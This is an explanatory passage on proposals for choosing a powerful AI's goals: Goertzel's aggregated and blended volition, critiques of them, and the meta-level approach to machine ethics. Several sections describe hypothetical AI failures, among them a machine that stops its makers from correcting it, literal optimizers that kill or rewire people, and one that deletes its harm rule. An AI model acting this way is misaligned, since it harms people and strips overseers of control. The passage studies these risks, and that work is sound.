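A designer could try to repair CAV by recording the goal as "drive out the outsiders *if they are dangerous*". Once B is gone, this goal no longer requires anyone to leave. But some of the six may want the outsiders gone even if they are harmless. To find out which ones, the designer has to work out what each person would want if they knew that the outsiders were harmless, which is already a short extrapolation. Without any extrapolation, CAV will sometimes keep goals that rest on mistakes.

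Even if extrapolation left all ten people's views unchanged, CEV would probably not drive anyone out, because six against four falls far short of the strong agreement it requires. Goertzel's search has no such threshold, so it always selects the highest-scoring set, even when the population is badly split. A minimum score would be easy to add, but he did not propose one.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) uses an example more favorable to CAV. Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians, but he deeply wants to be a nonviolent person. CEV would leave out the killing because of what Bob aspires to, while CAV would leave it out because presumably few people share the desire and because it doesn't fit the most compact and consistent account of human values. CAV's approach works here as long as Bob is unusual, but in Case 2 he is in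 the majority.

### Scoring by the people a set suits worst

The type of average is the most obvious thing to change. Computer scientists have studied this choice in work on belief merging, which combines the beliefs of several people or databases into one set and is closely similar to CAV in its formal structure. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) describes methods that measure the distance between two descriptions of the world by counting the entries on which they differ, as in the example above, and then combine these distances with a chosen function. These methods select only from descriptions that meet certain fixed constraints, whereas Goertzel weighed consistency against the other criteria.

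*A Forgetting-based Approach to Merging Knowledge Bases* (2013) compares methods of this kind, including one that adds up everyone's distances and one that uses only the largest. A large enough group can determine the result under the first method, but the number of people who hold a view makes no difference under the second.

If the program scores each set by the group it suits worst, both groups' own sets in Case 2 get zero, because neither matches the other group on anything. The other six sets tie at 0.333. After the program excludes contradictions and the false belief, "H only" and the empty set remain. Neither group has imposed its whole set on the other, but the outsiders' safety depends on how the program breaks the tie. If it uses the ordinary average, H wins again.

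This method also weakens the evidence criterion in Case 1. "B and P" now scores 0.667 and "P only" scores 0.333, so the false belief remains unless its penalty exceeds 0.333, five times the earlier figure. A penalty tuned under one type of average could give a very different result under another.

People can also cheat by misreporting their views. Case 1 and Case 2 differ only in what the six say about P. If the six accept all three entries but care most about H, they can turn Case 1 into Case 2 by denying that they hold P. A merging method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting in this way, and Goertzel's criteria don't guarantee that.

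His claim about the parameters is therefore only half convincing. He was right that any precise version of CEV would need settings too, and it is better to make them explicit. But he described the results as a family of human-friendly goal sets, and in Case 2 some ordinary settings give a set that is not friendly to everyone. People arguing about the parameters would really be arguing about the outcomes, and whoever won would have considerable control over which goals counted as humanity's.

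### How CAV does on Mijic's list

Goertzel judged that CAV met the spirit of three of Mijic's five properties: collecting goals from people while the AI runs, factual correctness, and aggregation. He is clearly right about collecting goals and aggregation. His claim about factual correctness is generous, because Mijic wanted the AI to revise preferences that rest on false beliefs, and in Case 2 CAV corrects the belief but leaves the preference unchanged.

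CAV is neutral about whether there should be only one superintelligence. A single dominant AI could use it, and so could one of many AIs with similar power. Goertzel also suggested creating a group of AIs with different parameter settings. This would spread the risk of a bad choice, but some of the AIs would then have the bad setting.

The definition of CAV does not include reflection. Goertzel admitted that his amendment, which counts only what people want "in a reflective frame of mind", fell far short of the deep reflection in CEV. The amendment would not change the result in Case 2 if the six hate the outsiders even when calm. Goertzel also thought it would be wise to teach people to reflect on their goals before running CAV, but noted that this was advice on using the method rather than part of it.

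### Objections from the blog's readers

The first commenter on Goertzel's post pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted provably Friendly AI, and that CAV almost certainly wasn't provably Friendly. Goertzel agreed and added a note to the post. He doubted that CEV would be provably Friendly either, and thought it might be possible to prove some interesting theorems about CAV's benefits and limits even without an absolute guarantee.

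Two days later, Goertzel discussed the matter again in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), and Yudkowsky commented that Goertzel had misunderstood the purpose of the proof. It would cover only what happens inside the computer. It would show that the AI will try to achieve its goal, given its beliefs, and will keep this property as it rewrites itself, but not that its actions would have good results in the physical world. Such a proof could in principle apply to an AI with either CEV or CAV as its goal, but it would not show which goal is better.

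Goertzel revised the post, but he remained unsure how useful such a proof would be. In an extreme example, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000. An AI that intelligent could then cause Earth's destruction even if its goals were impeccable and had been proved stable.

He preferred to aim for an AI whose benefits people could predict statistically. In his model, the AI and its environment each change step by step in response to the other, and a function $G$ measures how good the resulting states of the environment are. CAV was one candidate for $G$. The AI would try to make $G$ as large as possible within certain constraints. It would also try to keep its future success at this as simple as possible to estimate from everything humanity has observed. Designers might also require the estimate to be simple enough for a well-educated person to follow.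 He called this kind of AI a Simple Optimization Machine.

The second objective is a sensible addition because it gives the AI a reason to avoid clever plans that nobody can check. But Goertzel didn't explain how to derive $G$ from CAV. CAV produces a set of goals and beliefs, while $G$ has to assign a number to whole stretches of history, and people could easily disagree about which histories satisfy "protect everyone equally."

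Another reader, Ed Porter, noticed that the criteria don't account for how much a goal matters to the people who hold it. Many people think it is sometimes fair for a minority's strong desire to outweigh a majority's weaker one. In Case 2, suppose each of the four cares twice as much about H and P as each of the six does. If the four's answers on those entries count double, the result is eight to six against H and eight to six for P. The program would then choose "P only" once the evidence criterion had removed B.

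Weights of this kind would be an improvement, but they protect a minority only if its members care more than their opponents. Six fanatics would do even better with the weights than without them. Somebody would also have to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes. David Hart, who had worked with Goertzel on OpenCog, guessed that importance belonged in CAV and would appear in later versions, since OpenCog already tracked the importance of its pieces of knowledge. Goertzel said that Porter's points were important and belonged in a more thorough write-up. Goertzel and Pitt's restatement two years later does not add the weights.

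Porter also wanted the search to value a healthy variety of goals and beliefs. Favoring compactness works against this, because a short description has little room for unusual concerns. This raises a problem similar to Yudkowsky's worry about a list of ten moral principles. The similarity criterion helps protect common concerns, since leaving one out makes the set less like people's own. It gives much less protection to concerns that only a few people have.

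Goertzel expected to learn people's goals and beliefs from brain scans. A reader named Tim Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before the scanners. Goertzel answered that an AI "oriented generally toward pleasing people" might invent the scanners itself and then put CAV into practice. Tyler replied that this assumed the problem was already solved, because the difficulty lies in getting the first AI right. Goertzel agreed that this was the hard problem and said he had spent most of his research energy on it for fourteen years.

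Tyler was right, because if people can already build a powerful AI that reliably wants to please them, they need CAV much less, and if they can't, CAV comes too late to help. Goertzel and Pitt later offered a better answer that didn't require scanners. They thought researchers could make CAV practical with existing social science and psychology, by asking people about their values, testing their reactions to real and imaginary situations, and using structured discussions to find values that everyone could accept.

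Surveys remove the dependence on future technology, but they make it easier for people to misreport what they want. They may also miss the goals people act on. In the same paper, Goertzel and Pitt observed that the goal a person seems to be pursuing can be very different from the one they think they are pursuing. This is awkward for CAV because Goertzel had defined volition as roughly what a person chooses, and a questionnaire records what the person says.

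Porter and Tyler also doubted that the people who control powerful AI would let it serve everyone equally. Porter expected governments, companies and other strong interests to use it to increase their own power, and wanted to make society wiser and its institutions more accountable first. Goertzel declined to estimate the odds that a government would adopt CAV. He could imagine a private organisation building the AI, giving it CAV's goals and then making a deal with governments, but the builders would still have to want to share control.

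### Did anyone build the prototype?

Goertzel's main practical argument for CAV was that programmers could try it immediately, on agents controlled by OpenCog or on even simpler agents whose goals and beliefs are explicit logical statements. He accepted that the results might not carry over to humans or to highly intelligent AIs, but he expected to learn something about how the process behaves. The ten-person example is about the smallest version possible, and it already shows the problem with hostile majorities. A prototype could have tested how often that problem arises with hundreds of entries, and how sensitive the outcome is to the parameters.

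Nobody seems to have implemented CAV, or at least there is no published account of it. In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, Goertzel still described it as a research problem that he hoped mathematics and computer experiments could address in the near future. Nearly two years later, Goertzel and Pitt reported no experiment with it. The OpenCog agents they were then working on, which lived in virtual worlds, had much simpler goals: to keep up their energy, become more certain about their surroundings, and seek the company of other agents. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen even the social goals specifically to promote friendliness, because they were still studying how different drives interact.

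The AI Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, last updated in 2020, describes CAV as intended for prototyping and mentions no implementation. Goertzel continued his own project and remained interested in how an AI's goals change, the subject of *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). But in *OpenCog Hyperon*, an AI's top-level goals come from its programmers, from concepts the system forms itself, or from both.

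## What did coherent blended volition change?

Goertzel returned to the subject in a February 2012 paper with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente. They did not think anyone could guarantee that an advanced AI would be Friendly. A proof would need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have struggled for centuries to formalise human morality. It would probably also need big advances in several branches of mathematics, and perhaps a formal model of the physical world. Goertzel and Pitt instead listed nine ways to improve the odds. Several concern how to build and teach the AI, for example by giving it stable goals and ethical lessons suited to its stage of development. The fifth is to connect it closely to people through the internet. The sixth, which includes coherent blended volition (CBV), is to bring people with very different views into deep discussions that build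 consensus.

CBV was presented mainly as a better name for CAV, which readers could easily mistake for an average of everyone's views. But CBV also added a condition and changed who should combine those views.

### A blend instead of an average

The word "blended" comes from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who argued that people form new ideas by combining selected parts of old ones. A houseboat, for example, has the bedrooms and kitchen of a house and floats like a boat, but it has no foundations and may never travel. You couldn't get this idea by averaging a house and a boat. Goertzel and Pitt described a good conceptual blend as compact and similar to each of its source ideas, but also a new whole.

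Suppose half of a town wants to dam the river for electricity, and the other half wants to leave it alone because their ancestors are buried on the banks. Averaging their wishes might produce a dam of half the height, which would flood the graves and generate little power. Blending them might produce a set of small turbines that sit in the current and leave the banks dry. To find that option, the townspeople have to learn that one side wants the dam because it cares about electricity, and the other opposes it because it cares about the graves.

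CAV could also arrive at a set of goals that nobody held before, because its program considers many candidates. But it scores each candidate by its average similarity to people's views, so leaving out something that matters enormously to a few people barely lowers the score. CBV requires all parties, including those few, to agree that the blend contains enough of the essence of their own views.

Goertzel and Pitt didn't repeat CAV's requirement that the evidence support the chosen beliefs. If a goal rests on a mistake, it seems people would have to talk one another out of it.

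### What happens to Bob and the Martians?

Both CEV and CAV drop Bob Jones's wish to kill all Martians. CEV drops it because he hopes to be nonviolent, and CAV because few people share it. If most people hated Martians but hoped to outgrow their hatred, CEV would still drop the killing, while CAV might well keep it. If only Bob hated Martians and he had no wish to stop, CAV would still drop the killing. CEV might find that Bob's own volition included it, and would then reject it only because almost nobody else agreed.

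Goertzel and Pitt did not say how CBV would treat Bob. Presumably someone would ask him whether he accepted a blend, so no machine would have to predict his answer. The Bob in their example would probably accept a blend without the killing, because he could see his hope for nonviolence in it. A Bob who was proud of his hatred could rightly complain that the blend left out the essence of his view. The Martians would have no say unless someone invited them to take part.

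### People take over the program's job

In CEV, a highly intelligent program extrapolates people's wishes and works out where they cohere. CBV gives both jobs to people, who would do them together with help from the Global Brain, the paper's term for the system that people, computers, stored data and the internet form together. Goertzel and Pitt expected this process to involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV. That is plausible, because people in a long and serious discussion learn new facts, think further than they otherwise would, and change one another's minds.

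In Yudkowsky's terms, CBV can extrapolate only over a short distance, to wishes that people can reach by talking, while a superintelligence might go further. The participants would therefore understand the result, which addresses much of Goertzel's worry about a machine telling Fred what he really wants. But a cruelty that nearly everyone in an era accepts might survive the discussion, and Yudkowsky had wanted the machine to look ahead partly to catch such cruelties.

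This is a much bigger change than the new name suggests. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that collective values should be defined by people through collaboration "rather than delegated to a machine optimization process". CAV was such a process too, because a program searched for the set of goals with the best score. Goertzel and Pitt also distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones, who claim to know what is best for everyone. They used this point to argue for open-source development, but it is equally a reason not to let a small team choose the settings for CAV.

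They also made a practical argument that internet tools for deep discussion, though difficult to build, would be much easier to build than software that could extrapolate humanity's wishes, and would likely arrive sooner. This is probably right, but such tools could exist for years without getting enemies to agree.

### How would people produce a blend?

Goertzel and Pitt wanted long exchanges about difficult matters, including people's feelings, between people who would not normally meet. They admitted that the internet of 2012 was not much help. It let people with rare interests find each other, such as the few hundred who want to converse in predicate logic, but it also let them avoid everyone else. Short posts encouraged skimming and insults, and search engines showed people what they already found comfortable.

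The main model for coherent blended volition was a method that Adam Kahane described in *Solving Tough Problems* (2004) and that had helped end apartheid in South Africa peacefully. People who disagree explore several possible futures together in great detail, and as they do, they form emotional bonds and begin to understand one another. Concrete situations also loosen each side's abstract ideas, and blends can emerge that nobody with only one point of view would have thought of.

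South Africa is an encouraging case because the disagreement was about as deep as political disagreements get, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work for CBV. The country also had formal negotiations, foreign pressure and an election, so it is hard to tell how much the scenarios contributed. The participants had to share a country whether or not they agreed, which gave them a strong reason to settle. Scenario exercises are also designed for small groups, and Goertzel and Pitt offered no tested way of extending them to humanity.

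They suggested several tools that might work on a larger scale:

- **Moderated discussion.** On a well-run mailing list, the moderator removes insults so that people feel safe to say what they think. Opponents may still disagree at the end, but they can see where their values diverge. An AI could moderate such discussions between large groups.
- **Direct democracy with personal profiles.** Few people have time to study every public decision. An AI could decide routine matters from a profile of each person's beliefs and let people step in whenever they wished. If an issue proved contentious, the AI would start a deeper discussion between the two sides.
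- **An AI-run Delphi process.** In the Delphi method, experts submit their views anonymously, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond in another round. An AI facilitator could handle far more experts, pick people who are known to disagree, and identify the conflicts to discuss next.

The profiles bring back a modest form of the extrapolation that CBV was supposed to avoid, because a profile that votes for you is a machine's prediction of what you would choose. You can overrule its vote, but only if you notice the decision.

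"Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" also gives a real example of people writing rules together online. In 2007 the New Zealand Police let the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki before a draft went to parliament. This shows that many strangers can contribute to a serious document, but not that they can reach agreement, because parliament still had to decide.

### Two charges against CEV

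Goertzel and Pitt called CEV a moving vision but doubted that anyone could implement it in a way that was convincingly right, because choosing among the many possible implementations would take many subtle human judgements that nobody could make rigorous. This is true of the 2004 essay, but it's an odd complaint from Goertzel, who had called CAV's many open parameters a feature. CBV requires judgements too, such as whom to invite and how long the talks should last. Its best defence is that the participants judge whether enough of their views has survived. In CEV, the programmers would have to choose most of the settings before anyone saw a result.

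The other criticism was that CEV assumes, without strong reason, that people's extrapolated wishes will converge and cohere. The authors argued that equally intelligent people can have very different ethics because they had their experiences in a different order and may have started from different assumptions in childhood. More knowledge and thought might not lead them to agree. Even if their wishes did converge, the result might not reflect human needs in a way people could understand.

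Yudkowsky only hoped for coherence and planned for its absence, so it is too strong to say that CEV assumes it. CEV also needs less agreement than that criticism implies. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that people often have different preferences without coming into conflict, so an AI with well-chosen goals would not need everyone to agree on everything.

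The argument about lasting disagreement also causes trouble for CBV. If two people would still disagree after learning all the facts and thinking for as long as they liked, a few months with a moderator probably won't unite them. CBV does have one advantage here, because the parties only have to *accept* the same result, not want the same things. In the river example, both halves of the town can accept the turbines and go on disagreeing about the dead. But CBV, unlike CEV, needs everybody to accept the result.

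### Does everyone get a veto?

Goertzel and Pitt described the consent condition in two ways. In the paper's introduction, they wrote that the parties must agree "to some extent" for the blend to be broadly acceptable, but later they wrote that "everybody has to agree". The LessWrong wiki uses the stricter version, in which every person must agree and no human would object to the result.

Taken strictly, the condition gives every person a veto, and it then becomes almost impossible to satisfy. Suppose each person has a 99.9% chance of accepting a proposed blend, and that people decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is

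$$0.999^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people. For a thousand people this is about 37%. For ten thousand it is about one in 22,000, and for the whole of humanity it is effectively zero. People in a discussion don't decide independently, of course, and the discussion is supposed to bring them closer. But it would have to win over literally everyone, including people who enjoy saying no.

A veto also rewards stubbornness. If the others need your agreement, you can get more by claiming that a minor preference is essential to your view. Nobody can easily check that claim, because only you know what you consider essential.

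Giving the veto to groups instead of individuals would make agreement more likely, since a few hundred delegates might reach one, as treaty negotiators sometimes do. But someone would have to decide which groups get a delegate, and people who disagree with their own group would lose the protection of a veto.

CBV's veto fixes the worst fault of CAV, which could let a hostile majority write the expulsion of a minority into the AI's goals. The minority can refuse, but the majority can also refuse any blend that protects the minority, so the outcome depends on what happens when the two groups don't agree.

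Goertzel and Pitt did not say what should happen if the talks broke down. They thought governments were very unlikely to ban AI development and that a ban would probably fail, so a breakdown would not stop anyone from building the AI. Its goals would presumably come from whoever built it. People who trust the builders could therefore hold out for more in the talks, while people who fear the builders would have to accept almost anything. CEV's rule for this situation is that the AI should do nothing or shut down. That rule doesn't stop other builders either, but it doesn't give one side an advantage.

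The looser reading, in which people agree "to some extent", avoids the deadlock. But someone has to decide how much agreement is enough and whose refusal to ignore, so the minority could end up in the same position as under CAV.

### Who moderates?

Moderators have more power than they seem to. They decide who takes part and which remarks count as insults, and in a Delphi process the facilitator also writes the summary that everyone responds to. A facilitator who wanted a particular result could make it much more likely by describing one side's position slightly better than the other's.

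Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AI to do much of this work, and in the Delphi proposal they relied on its "assumed vast intelligence". This is circular, because an AI that clever needs good goals before it starts moderating the discussions that are supposed to supply those goals. Tim Tyler made a similar objection to CAV's brain scanners.

The circularity is less serious if a weaker system can moderate. Current language models can summarise thousands of submissions, so that task does not require vast intelligence. Participants could also compare summaries from several human and artificial moderators to make bias easier to notice, though somebody would still have to choose the moderators.

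### Can people finish in time?

A blend is useful only if people complete it before someone builds a powerful AI. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that the discussion tools had to become good and popular quickly enough to guide the first highly powerful AIs, and called this a significant challenge. They also noted that computer hardware and programming tools are easier to improve step by step than discussion tools and attract far more money.

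Their answer was the last of their nine ways, which was to develop advanced AI *sooner*. Turning the same ideas about AI into a working system would take longer with the computers of 2012 than with those of 2022, so starting early would give people more time to study ethics alongside the technology. They wanted the discussion tools and the AI to advance quickly together, before better hardware allowed less careful groups to rush ahead.

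An early start could work if slow hardware was the main limit on progress, because people would have longer to learn from half-finished systems. But it also helps everyone else working on AI, and may bring forward the date by which the blend has to be ready. The paper doesn't estimate how long a worldwide blend would take, so readers can't tell from it whether an early start gains more time than it loses.

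LessWrong readers largely passed over CBV and discussed the paper's other proposals. The person who started the thread *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, which shares the paper's title, thought the overall approach could perhaps work if AI improved gradually, but did not expect it to work in a hard takeoff, in which an AI very quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One commenter found the argument for building AI sooner a little shaky and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it.

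Another commenter sketched a different way for a community to control an AI's goals. Members would earn reputation points for good behaviour, recorded on a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. They could spend points to change the weight of one of the AI's lesser goals, and more important goals would require more points. Nobody could change the highest goal, which was to be friendly. This scheme has no universal veto and could produce a decision at any time. But it gives more power to people the community already approves of, so it offers little protection to an unpopular minority.

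### A set of goals or a peace process?

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel separated the content of an AI's goals from the machinery that pursues and preserves them, and offered CAV as a way to derive the content. CBV has the same purpose, since its result is meant to guide an AI's top-level goals. But CAV described what a good set of goals looks like, so a program could compare two candidates. CBV keeps a little of this description, since the blend should be a compact and harmonious whole. Otherwise, a blend is judged by whether people accept it, which can't be determined without holding the discussion.

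CEV is arguably only a procedure too, but it is supposed to produce something an AI can act on, while a negotiation usually produces a text. Negotiators often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. If the blend says "respect every community's traditions", one group may think this protects its children's right to leave the community, while another thinks it protects the community's right to keep them. Both can honestly say that the essence of their view has survived, but an AI that acts on the text has to choose one reading. Goertzel and Pitt recommended that an AI's top goals include a better understanding of its other top goals. This would help, but the AI would still have to work out what people meant, which is part of what CEV does.

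Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, took up Goertzel and Pitt's aim of improving the odds and argued that ethics itself should work like negotiation. Standard moral theories assume that one person can apply a principle to the facts and work out what to do. In a negotiation, no party can define the outcome in advance or compute it alone, because people may change their view of their interests and think of new options as they talk.

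Cox's example came from a class taught by the philosopher Michael Sandel. Students had to imagine a doctor with four patients who each need a different organ, and one healthy patient whose organs could save them all. One student proposed taking the organs from one of the four, who would die anyway, and saving the other three. Sandel remarked that this spoiled the point of the example. Cox thought teachers should encourage this kind of thinking, which is close to what Goertzel and Pitt hoped to get from blending.

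On this view, CBV's inability to specify its result beforehand is not a defect. Cox thought an AI could learn to negotiate in this way and would then be more likely to treat people as partners and look for solutions that benefit both sides. He also saw the danger, and recalled the Athenians at Melos, who told a weaker city that the strong take what they can. Negotiation protects people best when the other side needs their agreement, but a superintelligence may not need it.

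### What Goertzel did with the idea later

*The Engineering and Development of Ethics* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014), a textbook chapter that Pitt helped to write, repeats the 2012 paper's advice to read Yudkowsky's essay and judge it for oneself. Goertzel later turned to other sources for an AI's goals. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he proposed that programmers supply the first top-level goals in ordinary language. His provisional list began with joy, growth and choice, and also included human fulfilment and the AI's own preservation. The AI would learn the details of human values by living and working with people, and might eventually revise the goals.

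This is very different from asking everyone to accept a blend. Goertzel expected the AI to settle most contradictions in human values in favour of modern culture, and acknowledged that people who prefer older values would be less happy with the result. Under the strict consent condition, those people could have blocked it. He also acknowledged that the list closely matched his own values. The 2012 paper had already mentioned his view that a Friendly AI should promote "Joy, Growth and Freedom", so he had a preferred answer even while proposing to let humanity work one out.

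He developed the approach in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, which proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it through shared experience as it develops. It also proposes that an AI that starts with such values and repeatedly improves itself will end up roughly where humans would if they increased their own intelligence. If so, the AI's own development would be a kind of extrapolation that required nobody's consent at any stage.

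By 2024 he also doubted one of CBV's premises. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he argued that human goals are so ambiguous and changeable that a precise copy of any particular set would probably not be coherent inside an AI. He suggested that AIs that reflect on their goals in close collaboration with diverse human communities would come fairly close to CEV. He kept the collaboration from 2012 but compared the result to Yudkowsky's idea rather than his own.

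Goertzel's wish for broad participation has outlasted the consent condition. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025), he argued that an AI is less likely to have narrow and destructive goals if thousands or millions of people help to develop and govern it. He gave no rule for settling their disagreements. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalled a book he had read as a boy in the 1970s, whose author wanted the United Nations to give people computers so that they could vote on the purpose of powerful new technologies. But he did not propose a vote on an AI's goals. When Shapira asked whether he would welcome a company that pushed AI to superintelligence with no selfish motive and no other aim, Goertzel said no, because he would much rather give the AI an explicitly compassionate goal system. He then compared bringing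 up such an AI to raising a child.

Goertzel's recent technical work also leaves the choice to designers. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes conversational agents that try to keep a set of needs, such as competence, affiliation and nurturing, within acceptable ranges. A companion and a research assistant can share this design but give the needs different weights. The agents adapt their responses to a model they build of each user, but the needs and their basic weights come from the design rather than from any collective agreement.

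## What did the Singularity Institute mean by a meta-level approach to machine ethics?

Goertzel tried to change what CEV requires of an AI. Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper for the Singularity Institute kept the proposal, which Tarleton credited to Yudkowsky, but put it in plainer terms for researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act ethically. According to the paper, the builders of a very capable AI should give it a system for discovering what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have, rather than program a particular moral theory into it.

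In a meta-level approach, a programmer gives the machine a way of finding out which answers to moral questions people would want it to use, instead of supplying the answers directly. The programmer does not have to write a rule such as "keep your promises unless breaking one would save a life", or have any view about promises.

### Three ways to build a moral machine

Machine ethics was so young that researchers had not settled on a name for it. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach 2007) also listed machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality. Most of the field's problems were near-term. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson 2007) cited South Korea, where more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists were trying to put a robot in every home by 2010.

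Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen surveyed this work in their book *Moral Machines*. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, they were concerned with "functional morality". A machine has functional morality if it monitors and adjusts its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect, even if it isn't conscious. They sorted the research into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, as Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit had done in *Artificial morality* (2005).

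A robot that brings patients their medicine might meet a patient who refuses her pills. In a *top-down* approach, the programmers start with a moral theory, and the robot applies it to the facts. They might tell the robot to do whatever produces the most good, or never to override a competent patient.

In a *bottom-up* approach, the robot learns. The programmers might show it thousands of refusals and what good nurses did about each. In a talk, Wallach (2007) traced such methods to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology, theories of learning, and engineers' habit of adjusting a system until it does what they want.

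A *hybrid* does some of each. For example, the robot might learn from nurses how bad each outcome is, then apply a fixed rule to what it has learned. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes hybrids of this kind and still uses the three categories.

Each approach depends on something the builders may not have. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, top-down methods assume that people already know enough and only need to translate their knowledge into code, while bottom-up methods assume that someone can supply enough correctly labelled examples. Programmers can check a top-down system more easily, and its decisions can be justified by principles that people understand, but a bottom-up system may cope better with the messy facts of a particular case.

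### What changes with a more capable machine

Tarleton had already asked whether these methods would carry over to much more capable machines. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that machine ethicists usually had in mind machines more autonomous than existing ones but less autonomous than humans. These ethicists also assumed that people would develop the machines step by step and that the machines would operate within a human society. Shulman and his colleagues thought this was realistic for the near future and made the problem much simpler. But neither assumption has to hold for a machine with human-level or greater abilities.

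If the medicine robot handles a refusal badly, the harm is limited, a nurse will probably notice, and the manufacturer can fix the next version. But a machine that can out-plan its makers might prevent them from correcting it, and if its first mistake is large enough, nobody will be left to build another version.

In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), the same three authors examined consequentialism, a popular candidate for a top-down theory. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, but philosophers disagree about which results count and how to add them up. The paper calls these unsettled choices "free variables".

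A programmer who wants to build a consequentialist machine must still decide, for example, whether it should maximise total or average welfare. Suppose that the machine can bring about a world of 10 billion people with a welfare of 8 each, or a world of 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so a machine that maximises the total chooses the second world. The averages are 8 and 1, so a machine that maximises the average chooses the first.

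The paper also compared a machine that runs on a moral theory with a human who professes the same theory. A human utilitarian usually has ordinary sympathies as well, and friends who would object, so she is unlikely to follow her principles to a monstrous conclusion. A machine that has only the principles lacks these restraints. The paper concluded that machine ethics could not fully succeed without moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements. This gives designers a reason to study people as well as theories, though it isn't yet an argument for CEV.

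### The argument for going up a level

Tarleton wrote that programming in a specific theory would face "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". With the help of Yudkowsky's essay and the 2009 papers, one can spell the argument out roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right, and every well-known theory has serious counterexamples.
2. Programmers who write one of these theories into a powerful AI impose their own view on everyone else.
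3. The more capable the AI, the more harm an error in its theory can do, and the harder it is for people to correct.
4. Programmers can build a procedure for discovering what people would want on reflection without first settling which theory is right.
5. They should therefore build the procedure.

CEV resembles a bottom-up approach because the AI gets its values from people. But a machine that learns only from examples also learns people's mistakes. If engineers in 1800 had trained one on the verdicts of respected judges, it would have learned that a married woman's property belongs to her husband. An AI using CEV would predict whether the judges would still think so if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

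The first two steps are persuasive. The third is true, but it also counts against CEV, because an error in the procedure would do more harm in a more capable AI too. Yudkowsky's safeguards, self-revision and the safe shutdown, help with failures the system can detect. They do little about a procedure that runs smoothly but gives a wrong answer, since the AI would use the same faulty procedure to decide whether to revise it.

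Step 4 is the most doubtful because it assumes programmers know how to build such a procedure. Tarleton did not claim that they did, and he acknowledged that parts of the approach were underspecified or uncertain, proposing them as areas for further research.

### What happens to simple moral theories

Much of the support for the first step came from two other members of the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012). *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* asked readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it to. The genie says it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone describes to it.

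The genie is dangerous because it is enormously powerful and completely literal. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that a self-improving AI could have both properties. They tried several instructions on a machine of this kind, with results like these:

| What the builders ask for | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| The most pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that each repeat one maximally pleasant experience |
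| The most human pleasure, defined by brain activity | Alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground feels wonderful |
| The least human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| The most satisfied human desires | Rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground |
| Obedience to "do not harm humans" | Delete the rule if it stands outside the machine's goals, or follow a faulty definition of "harm" if it is one of them |

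A machine with the goal that sounds most humane, satisfying as many desires as possible, may achieve it more easily by replacing people's desires than by building a world that suits them. People have inconsistent preferences, which no possible world could satisfy, and they also want things that other people don't want them to have.

Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected bottom-up methods. A machine might learn the wrong principle because of a coincidence in its examples, and a very intelligent machine would create situations unlike any it had trained on. They quoted the story of an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well, but someone then realised that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. The story may be a legend, but real networks make this kind of mistake.

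In an article published by IEET, the philosopher John Danaher pointed out that these objections attack two different claims. The top-down cases cast doubt on whether an AI with the best available moral principles would be safe, and the bottom-up cases on whether people could easily give it those principles. CEV answers the first doubt better than the second, because an AI that works out people's extrapolated wishes from their brains and behaviour is also generalising from limited evidence to situations nobody has met, and could make the same kind of mistake as in the tank case.

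Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged that their thought experiments don't prove that every moral theory would fail. They named more than a dozen theories they had no space to examine, including virtue ethics and Kant's, and invited readers to try them. But the examples do show that a theory can look reasonable when humans apply it with common sense and still be disastrous when a machine follows it literally, which is enough reason for a careful builder to hesitate.

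### Do people know what they value?

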